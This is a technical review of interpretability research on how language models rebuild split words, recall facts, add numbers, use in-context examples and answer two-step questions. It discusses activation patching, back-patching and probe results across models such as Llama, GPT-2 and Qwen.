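Decoding a word from a hidden state doesn't show which component put it there. Busigin and Pinter tried to identify that component with activation patching, mainly in Llama 2-7B. They count layers from 0, so their Layer 1 is layer 2 here.

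Their measure of success is canonicity, the similarity between the split word's final fragment and the intact word in the last layer but one:

canonicity = cos(h₃₁(last fragment), h₃₁(intact word))

Here h₃₁ is the hidden state after layer 31 of 32, used because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token. When canonicity is higher, the model is also more likely to predict the same next token as it does after the intact word. Its top prediction matched for 78 per cent of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. After "ad" + "vanced", the model continues much as it does after "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

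Busigin and Pinter then built thousands of pairs of split words in which one split gives a good representation of its word and the other gives a bad one. Some pairs share an ending, such as "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). Others share a beginning, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51).

In the pairs with the same ending, the embedding at the second position is identical, so any difference there must come through attention from the first position. In the pairs with the same beginning, the causal mask makes the hidden state at "fo" identical at every layer, so the difference must come from the second token and how the model processes it.

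Take the attention output at "or" in layer 2 while the model reads "po" + "or", and put it in the same place while the model reads "err" + "or". If this output carries what the model needs to know about "po", the final hidden state should move towards "poor". Busigin and Pinter report how much of the gap between the failed and the successful split this closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

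On average, the patch raised the similarity to the successful split's word ("poor" in this example) from 0.44 to 0.69. The similarity for the successful split itself was 0.91, so the patch closed (0.69 − 0.44)/(0.91 − 0.44), or 53 per cent, of the gap. No other single component had a larger effect in these pairs. The patch also increased how often the model's top prediction matched its top prediction after the intact word, from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent of cases. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word had almost no effect on this rate.

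Early attention also moves information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no single-token version, Busigin and Pinter measured similarity to the successful run. The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words under the same measure.

Three of the layer's attention heads account for most of the effect. One closes 17 per cent of the gap by itself and two others close 7 per cent when patched together, but patching all three at once closes 39 per cent. The average cosine between their output and the embedding of the intact word is only 0.053. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the similarity is real but too small for the heads to be writing the complete word.

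In the pairs with the same beginning, patching the same attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were nearly the same (cosine 0.95), although the second token could have changed where the heads attend. Patching the output of layer 2's MLP closed 53 per cent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal about the first token and that the MLP combines it with the second.

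The attention result is convincing, but the MLP result has another possible explanation. The MLP's output in the "folder" run contains information about the second fragment, and patching it into the "food" run transfers that information, whether or not the MLP has combined it with "fo". The pairs with the same ending provide some evidence that the MLPs use both fragments. Only the first token differed in those pairs, yet patching MLP outputs closed up to 28 per cent of the gap (in layer 3). But Busigin and Pinter didn't run the interaction test described earlier, which could show whether the MLPs compose the fragments or only add their contributions.

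Setting the output of layer 2's MLP at the last fragment to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in layer 1 caused a similar drop. Removing any single MLP after layer 4 left canonicity above 0.93. These results are consistent with the model combining fragments in its early layers, although removing one later MLP would also have little effect if many of them shared the work.

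The hidden state after layer 3 already indicates whether a split will succeed. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average hidden state of the worst fifth of splits from that of the best fifth, and scored new splits by how far their hidden states lay along this direction. A successful split scored higher than a failed one in 94 per cent of comparisons, and in 91 per cent when they used the same direction on unfamiliar words inside Wikipedia sentences. Both figures exclude the middle 60 per cent of splits, which would be harder to classify.

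### Longer words and relays

Words with more fragments take more layers to combine, but not in proportion. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens and compared pairs that differed only in the first token, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the complete hidden state at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80 per cent of the gap between the two words. This was layer 3 for words of two tokens and layer 7 for words of six. Most of the increase came from the third token, which added about three layers.

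The threshold shows when enough information about the first token has reached the last position, which may be before the model has combined the fragments into a word. Patching a hidden state transfers everything in it, including fragments that the model hasn't combined yet. Since only the first token differs between the two words, the patch can work as soon as that information arrives. This probably explains part of the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' results, in which the last fragment resembled the intact word's embedding most closely around layer 15.

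The fragments in between help pass the information along. Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden state at a middle fragment in a successful run with the one from the failed run. Both runs have the same token there, so the two states could differ only in what that position had read from earlier ones. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position. So each position reads from earlier fragments before later ones read from it.

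Replacing all the middle positions together lowered canonicity at the last position by up to 9 per cent in three-token words and 21 per cent in five-token words. For comparison, a complete switch to the wrong word would lower canonicity by only about 55 per cent in the two-token pairs. In five-token words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each middle position separately, so these positions can partly substitute for each other as relays.

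*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most extreme split by giving three newer models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. A token of the normal text counted as recovered at a layer if it was among the five closest vocabulary entries at any position. On one set of science questions, the share of tokens recovered at each model's best layer was 96.8 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, 69.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 53.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B.

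The number of words a model recovers from fragments poorly predicts how much accuracy it keeps. Using fragments instead of normal tokens reduced Qwen's accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, but Llama's by 35.8. The layer at which a model recovers the words seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, whereas Llama recovered only about a quarter there and most of the rest in the middle and late layers. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words' directions from the hidden states, accuracy fell substantially if they started at an early layer, but hardly at all if they started at a late one. Llama's late recoveries therefore seem to contribute little to its answers.

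Yang and colleagues also prevented the characters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers, and recovery fell in all three models. This supports the view that attention in early layers collects the fragments. But their mask also stopped each character from attending to itself, which may have caused some of the drop.

### Why some models need more layers

Busigin and Pinter repeated their patching experiments in twelve models with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, attention first moved information from the earlier fragment to the last one, and the MLPs that mattered were in the same layers or just after. The number of layers this process took varied a lot, and the only feature that separated the models that needed few layers from those that needed many was how they represent positions.

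Some models learn a vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding. Llama uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi instead lowers each attention score in proportion to that distance. The table shows the layer, counted from 1, at which patching the last fragment's hidden state closed 80 per cent of the gap. The paper's summary counts from 0 and gives ranges of 1 to 5 layers for the RoPE models and 5 to 10 for those with learned positions.

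| Position method | Models | Gap closed at layer 2 | 80% closed, two tokens | 80% closed, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama 2-7B, Gemma 2 2B | 52–83% | layers 2–4 | layers 6–7 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 51% | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Learned positions | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo, two OPT models | 2–26% | layers 6–11 | layers 12–18 |

The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share their training data and tokenizer. At layer 2, patching closed 83 per cent of the gap in GPT-J, which uses RoPE, and 4 per cent in GPT-Neo, which uses learned position embeddings. GPT-J is also larger, but size probably doesn't explain the difference, because a Pythia model with RoPE reached 60 per cent with fewer parameters than GPT-Neo. The GPT-Neo figures are less certain than the rest because its successful and failed splits had to differ in canonicity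 by only 0.05, compared with 0.30 in Llama 2.

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with RoPE or ALiBi can attend precisely to the previous token from the start, while a model with learned positions must first identify that token. They describe this explanation as untested. A direct test would train two models that differ only in how they represent positions.

### What GPT-2's weights show

Evidence from GPT-2 complicates that explanation. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 model without running it on any text. This is possible because the input to that layer is simply a token embedding e plus a position vector p. Multiplying out the dot product of query and key gives six terms for each head:

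score(i,j) = (eᵢMeⱼ + pᵢMpⱼ + pᵢMeⱼ + eᵢMpⱼ)/(sᵢsⱼ) + (b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ)/sⱼ

M combines the head's query and key matrices, b comes from the query's bias, and s is the normalization divisor at each position. The term eᵢMeⱼ depends on the two tokens, and their positions affect it only through the divisors.

Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this term for all 50,257 entries in the vocabulary. In one head, " sap" scored highest, giving "sapiens", and "Al" came second, giving "Aliens". For " Jackson", the same head's top five included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". In general, this head favoured pairs that often occur next to each other in web text (average AUROC 0.88, where 0.5 is chance). Four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5, including one that strongly favours attending to copies of the current token.

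This score measures how common a pair is, so it doesn't distinguish fragments of one word from separate words that often appear together, such as a first name and surname.

One of the terms that depend only on position rises steadily towards the current position, and another rises and falls in waves. Together they also concentrate attention on the closest tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on real text, the head that favours "sapiens" attended much as these terms predict.

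A model with learned positions can favour nearby tokens in its first layer. Attending only to the previous token is more precise, and the slower models may have to learn to do this. Busigin and Pinter's explanation can be correct only if it depends on this difference in precision.

Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the first layer may contain the main mechanism of detokenization in GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter's results for two larger GPT-2 models make this unlikely, at least at those sizes. In both models, patching the last fragment after layer 2 closed only about 2 per cent of the gap, so very little of the necessary information had reached that fragment by then. The first layer's weights may prepare for detokenization but do little of it.

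The weights also don't show what limits this process to fragments. There must be some limit, because most tokens are complete words that don't need combining with their neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues call the limiting mechanism a "switch" and leave it for future work. The method is hard to apply to newer models because it relies on GPT-2's separate position vectors and bias terms, which models such as Llama 3 don't have.

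### Does the model look the word up or compute it?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP step as retrieval, in which the collected fragments act as a key and the MLP returns a stored vector for the word. Busigin and Pinter think the MLP instead applies a continuous transformation to the two fragments. When they multiplied the output of layer 2's MLP by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal strength, and then declined. They saw no sudden jump or plateau, so they rule out discrete retrieval.

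This conclusion is too strong, because the experiment scales the MLP's output after any retrieval happens. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 0), the MLP looks up the vector (0, 1) in a perfect dictionary, and their sum, (1, 1), represents the complete word. Scaling the retrieved vector by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 gives cosines with the complete word of 0.71, 0.95, 1, 0.95 and 0.86. This curve has the same shape as the one in the experiment, even though the lookup is discrete. The experiment does suggest that the later layers respond gradually to the strength of the MLP's output.

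A better test would gradually replace the attention signal for "err" with the one for "po" in the MLP's input and check whether the MLP's output jumps from one word's vector to another's or moves steadily between them.

The two positions are also closer than they appear. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it builds a word from several vectors and more than one layer can store the same word. Many neurons that each respond partly to a pair of fragments would fit that description and also produce a continuous transformation.

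The meaning of "limit" can't be inferred from "li" and "mit", so a model that gets from these fragments to the word must have learned the connection and stored it in some form. General knowledge of the fragments might be enough to work out the meaning of "prepared".

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence for this difference. They took 3,432 English words that six models can process either as one token or as two. They fed each fragment to the model separately, added the two vectors, and applied a rotation learned from 80 per cent of the words. For the rest, they checked whether the result was closest to the vector of the correct whole word. Addition did better than multiplication or taking the difference, and it worked better for words with meaningful parts than for roots such as "limit".

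In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the whole words well at every layer, while in Falcon and Qwen2.5 the match weakened towards the last layer. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match was moderate at the embedding and disappeared almost immediately afterwards, which Peng and colleagues interpret as nonlinear composition or memorization. When they fed both fragments to the model together, the match in Llama's middle layers became strong. However, the second fragment's vector could then already contain the whole word, so adding the first might contribute little.

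The experiment with separate fragments shows how well a whole word's vector can be predicted from its parts. It doesn't show how the model combines those parts when it reads a split word. A model could add the fragments' vectors even if it also had a stored entry for the word, or it could look up the entry even if the word's vector is close to the sum. The evidence supports the view that early MLPs help build the word, but it doesn't yet show what form the stored knowledge takes.

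### Words that have no single token

Canonicity is measured against the intact word, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as one token. In training, a model normally sees "poor" as one token and rarely, if ever, as "po" + "or", so their experiments show how it handles an unusual split of a familiar word. But the model has learned rare words, technical terms and many names as fragments from the start. Llama 3.1, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so it has no single-token vector for comparison. Busigin and Pinter say they can't tell whether the same mechanism handles such words.

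Kaplan and colleagues decoded most of these words from the last fragment in Llama 2. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the same technique to newer models to find new vocabulary entries for languages that current tokenizers split heavily. In Qwen3, for instance, a text in Odia takes about ten times as many tokens as its English equivalent.

Mehta and colleagues found that the beginning of a word can often be decoded in earlier layers than the whole word. For example, the name "Layla" is split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode "Lay" at the position of "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" at the position of "la" after the fifth. They saw the same pattern in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

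This resembles the relays in artificially split words, where the middle positions read from earlier fragments before passing information on. But decoding "Lay" at the middle position doesn't show that the last position uses it, since "la" could also read directly from "L" and "ay". The inserted vector again passes through the whole model, so the model might join "L" and "ay" only during this second run.

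Patching could settle this if researchers measured something other than canonicity. They could corrupt the middle fragments of a landmark's name at each layer and check at which layers this stops the model from naming the right city. This would also cover the words for which detokenization probably matters most, because the model has no single-token version to fall back on if it fails to combine their fragments. However, the result would also depend on whether the model recalls the city and moves the answer to the end of the prompt.

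## How names, facts, numbers and examples are combined over longer distances

To continue "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", a model has to rebuild the word "Colosseum" from its tokens and combine it with "in the city of", whose tokens are at other positions. Researchers have traced this kind of combination and three others that span more than a word: adding numbers, labelling a sentence by following examples in the prompt, and answering questions that require two facts.

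### Names and facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of the name, then restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the run without noise.

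Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the name's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model knows about a name at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

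They also changed facts by editing the weights of one MLP, and the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8 per cent of cases on one test. Hase and colleagues later showed that editing other layers can change a fact too, so a successful edit doesn't reveal where the model stored it.

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not when it moves. To find out when, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of layers (9 in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers. So the relation ("in the city of") reaches the last position in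 earlier layers than the name does, and this held for different word orders.

By the time the last position attends to the name, the hidden state at the name's last token represents much more than the name. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the logit lens turns this hidden state for "Iron Man" into tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues call this enrichment, and measured it as the share of the top 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The average of the name's token embeddings scored 4.1 per cent, while the hidden state at the last token reached nearly 50 per cent in the upper layers. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero lowered the score by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention outputs.

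The last step is to extract the one property that completes the prompt. In 68.2 per cent of the queries, at least one attention block wrote to the last position a vector whose top token was the final answer. At least one MLP did so in 31.3 per cent. In the name's own hidden state, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention doesn't just copy the most prominent property.

Information about the name and the relation therefore reaches the last position, but the model might only add their contributions there. Suppose "Colosseum" adds 3 to the logit for "Italy", 2 to "Rome" and 0 to "Paris", while "in the city of" adds 0, 2 and 2 to the same three logits. The totals are 3, 4 and 2, so "Rome" scores highest even though the interaction test would give zero. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the words outside the name, the extraction rate fell from 68.2 to 31.5 per cent.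 This drop doesn't show whether the model does more than add, because the block removes both what those words contribute themselves and any influence they have on what the heads select.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models and presented four small ones in detail. The early MLPs at the name's last token were again important in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention outputs had a larger effect than restoring MLP outputs. Both models belong to the Qwen family, so they count as one exception.

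The Qwen result is also hard to interpret. Choe and colleagues found that restoring the hidden state at the name's last token had nearly the same effect when they kept the output of early attention at its corrupted value. They think this test did not fully suppress attention. When they instead zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers, attention again mattered more than the MLPs.

Early attention in Qwen may bring the name's tokens together without storing the fact, which would also explain all three results. Restoring the attention output would then help a corrupted run, and removing it would harm a normal one. But that output would matter little once the hidden state at the last token was intact.

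### Numbers in a sum

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied how little communication between positions Llama-3-8B needs to complete sums such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". The model has 32 layers, represents each of these numbers as one token, and gets 99.4 per cent of such sums right. It could add 42 and 20 at the position of "20" and pass on 62, or send all three numbers to the last position and add them there.

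To test this, they replaced the hidden state at each position after the first few layers with an average:

new h(i) = average of h(i) over prompts with the same token at position i and other numbers elsewhere

The new vector at "20" is an average over sums whose second number is 20 and whose first number varies. It can still represent a 20 in the middle of a sum, but it contains no information about 42 or 62. The model still solved the sums when Mamidanna and colleagues made this replacement after layer 15, but failed when they made it after layer 16.

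Next, they allowed only the last position to read from the others, and reduced the number of layers in which it could do so. Layers 16 and 17 (numbered 15 and 16 in the paper) were enough. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position could not read from the others. Every position could still attend to the start-of-text token throughout, because it is an attention sink that the model needs. Under all of these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that it normally gets right.

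The transfer uses very few attention heads. Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers, and accuracy was still 95.5 per cent. Of the five remaining heads, one attended mainly to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. The unrestricted model depends on the same layers. When they prevented its last position from attending to the numbers in layer 16 alone, accuracy fell sharply on every arithmetic task they tried. Doing the same in layer 17 affected all but two tasks.

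These results show that the model doesn't need to compute 42 + 20 at an earlier position. It could still add the three numbers in two steps, because the last position has 15 layers in which to add two numbers first and the third later. The model may also combine numbers at earlier positions when nothing prevents it.

The same two layers were enough in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept at least 96.7 per cent of its correct answers on four tasks with three numbers. Results were worse for multiplying two numbers (71 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 50 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B). The older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed seven or eight layers for the transfer, starting at layer 10, and kept only 44 to 79 per cent of their correct answers.

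The restricted Llama-3-8B's success also depended on wording. It could complete "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but it solved less than 1 per cent of addition problems about John's and Jane's cookies, while the full model solved nearly all of them. In a word problem, the model has to work out from the surrounding words what to do with each number, which probably requires other positions to exchange information earlier. The method also requires each number to be a single token, so it doesn't yet work for Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits.

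### Examples in a prompt

A model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, the prompt might list film reviews that each end in "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a review without a label. The model then has to combine each earlier review with its label and compare the new review with the earlier ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that the label words collect information about the examples in early layers, and that the last position reads it from them in later layers. They tested the first part on GPT2-XL and GPT-J by preventing the label words from attending to anything before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but doing it in the last five had little effect. Doing the same to randomly chosen other words also had little effect.

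The evidence for the second part is mostly a correlation. In the deeper layers, the label word that received the most attention from the last position tended to be the model's answer, with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. In a practical test that also supports the second part, replacing the examples with stored hidden states of the label words lowered the model's performance only slightly and made it 1.8 times as fast.

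Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested this account on three newer models: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, so the models couldn't rely on what a label means. They scored each prompt by the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A score of 2 means the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

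Swapping the labels "foo" and "bar" everywhere in the prompt lowered Qwen's score by 7.18. To find where this effect comes from, Gao and Gao ran the original prompt but replaced some of its vectors with those from the swapped prompt. Replacing only the value vectors (which attention heads copy) at the label tokens in layers 22 to 30 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect.

The second change kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with one of the other class, which lowered the score by 2.87. This time the keys in the same layers, which affect where the heads attend, reproduced most of the effect (2.35). Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the score by only 0.08. So the hidden state at "foo" contains both the label and the class of the sentence before it. The last position uses the class to select which label to copy, a clear case of composing by selection.

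About 20 heads in layers 11 to 24 of Qwen write the class into the label tokens, and about 90 heads in the upper layers read it. No single writing head accounts for more than 5 per cent of the effect. Removing six of the most important heads did no more harm than removing six randomly chosen heads from the same layers. This transfer is much more spread out than arithmetic in Llama, which needs only a handful of heads.

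Label words therefore play the same role in newer models, but in different layers from those that Wang and colleagues identified. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, patching the keys and values at the label tokens had nearly all of its effect in the middle 14 layers and almost none in the first seven or the last seven. Information about the class seems to arrive in the middle layers, not the first five. Both findings could be correct, because a label word that can't attend to earlier tokens in the first five layers may not even encode that it follows a review. The two studies also used different models and labels. All of Gao and Gao's patching results come from tasks with two classes and at most twelve examples.

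### Two-step questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The answer to the first step, John Lennon, is called the bridge entity and does not appear in the prompt. Models often fail at such questions even when they can answer each step separately.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this in six Llama and Pythia models. They discarded questions that a model could still answer when either "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed, because a correct answer to those could be a guess. They then decoded hidden states with Patchscopes to find the layer at which each answer forms.

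When the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could typically read "John Lennon" at the position of "Imagine" in the early layers, and "Yoko Ono" at the last position in later layers. Between these two steps, information moves from the position of "Imagine" to the last position. They detected this transfer in 78 to 97 per cent of the correct cases, mostly in the middle layers, counting a case if any of three tests detected it. One test blocked the last position's attention to "Imagine" over seven layers.

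Mamidanna and colleagues think their arithmetic results contradict this sequence, because the numbers in a sum don't need to be combined before they reach the last position. But those numbers are all in the prompt, so the last position can read them directly. "John Lennon" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to recall the name from "Imagine" before later steps can use it.

### When the first step finishes too late

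This sequence suggests a reason why models fail. Suppose "John Lennon" is complete after layer k, so layer k + 1 is the first that can use it. Suppose also that only layers up to m can supply facts about him. The model can then answer only if

k < m

With k = 12 and m = 10, the model fails on the indirect question even though it has both the name and the fact. The hidden state contains Lennon only at layer 12, after it has passed layers 5 to 10, whose weights store the fact about his spouse. Layer 13 can't use those weights because each layer has its own. The direct question "The spouse of John Lennon is" works because the model can assemble the name from its tokens before layer 5, for example by layer 4.

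Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They took the hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer during a second run on the same prompt, and let the run continue. In the example, moving the hidden state from layer 12 back to layer 4 would let layers 5 to 10 process "John Lennon".

They tested back-patching on questions that a model had failed despite knowing both facts. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first became readable, using the paper's layer numbering, and the share of these questions that back-patching fixed.

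| Model (layers) | "John Lennon" readable, correct cases | "John Lennon" readable, failed cases | "Yoko Ono" readable, correct cases | Fixed by patching at "Imagine" | Fixed by patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
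| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

Back-patching fixed between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, so in many of these cases the information was present and the model could use it after another pass through the earlier layers. However, a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. The figures therefore show how often a suitable patch exists, but nobody knows in advance which one it is. Interpreting them also requires knowing how often the same number of arbitrary patches would produce the right answer by chance.

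The layers in the table only partly support the timing explanation. In Llama 3 8B, the first answer appeared three layers later in failed cases than in correct ones, as the explanation predicts. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed cases, yet Pythia 6.9B has the highest success rate for back-patching. In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last token than at "Imagine". Biran and colleagues suggest that the stages at the last position may fail more often.

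### What later studies found

Later work has found the same order of steps. In the model studied by *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), evidence for the bridge entity builds up until layer 5, and the final answer becomes more likely only after that. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for the heads that carry the bridge entity to the final answer by comparing how much each head matters when the model has to infer the entity with how much it matters when the question supplies it. In a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, the hidden state at the layer of one such head made the model write "Australia", the bridge entity.

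When a question takes more than two steps, the answers to those steps can become readable out of order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3-8B with questions of up to four steps. For two-step questions in Llama, the bridge entity became readable at the name around layer 5 and the final answer at the last token around layer 10. For four-step questions, the final answer became readable at about layer 4, before the first bridge entity at about layer 6, which couldn't happen if each step had to wait for the previous one.

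Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers recall many related facts at once, including the eventual answer, and that later attention selects among them. Some of the early answers could also be guesses. If the last step asks for a continent, for instance, a few answers are likely before the model has worked anything out. Liu and colleagues chose questions for which the model answered the whole question and each step correctly. This doesn't exclude guesses, which Biran and colleagues' filter was meant to do.

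*Back Attention* (2025) finds that the features for the bridge entity sometimes reach the last position only at layer 28, which leaves few layers to turn them into the final answer. This agrees with the timing explanation. A second reason for failure is that the same features also raise the score of the bridge entity itself, so the model may answer "John Lennon" because his name scores higher than the correct answer, "Yoko Ono".

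The bridge entity may also be in the wrong form for the second step. The first step produces "John Lennon" as an answer to write, but the second step uses it as a name to look up, and the model may represent these differently. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that transformers trained on a simple two-step task failed completely on new combinations of facts, but could combine the steps when training also included examples that map each bridge entity to itself. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a similar explanation for facts learned through fine-tuning, and describes training the model to store the bridge entity in the form that the second step reads.

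Back-patching moves a vector to an earlier layer without changing its form, so it gives some indication of how far each explanation applies. When a patch fixes a failure, the earlier layers could use the vector as it was or convert it, so the failure plausibly occurred because the vector originally appeared too late. No patch fixed 34 to 68 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and position. A mismatch in form or competition from the bridge entity may explain more of these cases.

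## Three senses in which a token's information can be lost

In the two-step questions that back-patching fixed, the hidden state contained what the model needed, but the remaining layers couldn't use it. Whether this information was "lost" depends on which of three senses is meant. A token is unrecoverable from a hidden state if no procedure, however complicated, could identify it from that vector. It is unreadable if no simple probe can do so. It is unused if the vector's information about it doesn't affect anything the model computes later.

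The strongest claim is that a token's information is unrecoverable, meaning that prompts with different tokens can produce exactly the same vector, so neither a probe nor a later layer could tell from that vector which token it was. The other two claims are independent of each other, since a probe can read tokens that the model ignores, and the model can use tokens that the probe can't read.

Each claim is about one position and one layer. By layer 10, the hidden state at the last fragment of "Colosseum" may have lost that fragment while a later position still holds a copy. Later positions can also get the fragment from an earlier layer. For example, an attention head in layer 4 at "of" reads the hidden states that layer 3 outputs, so it can copy the fragment before it disappears. Every token the model generates later also starts at layer 1 and can read the early hidden states of all previous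 positions. The embedding at layer 0 always contains the token, so a model never loses a token from all of its hidden states.

### An encrypted token

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of ten tokens, numbered 0 to 9, and one of its hidden states contains two numbers that relate to an earlier token. One is a key from 0 to 9, which depends on the rest of the prompt in a way that looks random. The other is a code, which is the last digit of the sum of the token's number and the key. If the token is 7 and the key is 5, the sum is 12, so the code is 2.

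Anyone who knows the scheme can recover the token, because 2 − 5 = −3 and adding 10 gives 7. But a linear probe trained on many such hidden states would do no better than guessing. A code of 2 comes up equally often with all ten tokens, and so does a key of 5. Only the combination identifies the token, and a linear probe can only add up separate contributions from the two numbers. The token is recoverable but unreadable for linear probes, though a nonlinear probe could learn the scheme from enough examples. If the hidden state contained the code without the key, the token would be unrecoverable from it, even if another position still held the key.

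The later layers determine whether the token is used, so this can't be determined from the two numbers alone. If an MLP subtracts the key and raises the logit of a word that often follows token 7, the token affects the prediction even though the probe couldn't detect it. If no later component uses the two numbers, the token has no effect through this hidden state.

### Token erasure in Llama

A word's fragments can be recoverable from the representation of the whole word even when it no longer encodes them directly. For example, Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". A vector that represents the city may no longer have a direction for "ary", but anyone who can identify the city from the vector can look up the fragments in the tokenizer.

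In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs of such a replacement in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. Each probe took a hidden state from one layer and predicted the token at the same position, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one. They then tested the probes on names in factual prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 prompts for Llama-2).

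On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth. At the last token of a name, it dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" would become hard for the probes to read at "Wars". Accuracy dropped the same way at the last token of words split into multiple tokens in Wikipedia articles, but much less at the first and middle tokens of names. When a name was a single token, the probes could still nearly always read the token before it.

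This pattern fits the evidence that models rebuild a word at its last fragment. But the probes may also have failed because the fragments take a different form at the last token once the model has combined them. Feucht and colleagues considered whether the training text contained too few names, and rejected this because the probes would then have done worse on the first and middle tokens of names too. That argument doesn't rule out a change of form at the last token, and a linear probe trained only on the last tokens of names might still be able to read the fragments. The result shows only that a probe trained on ordinary text can't read them.

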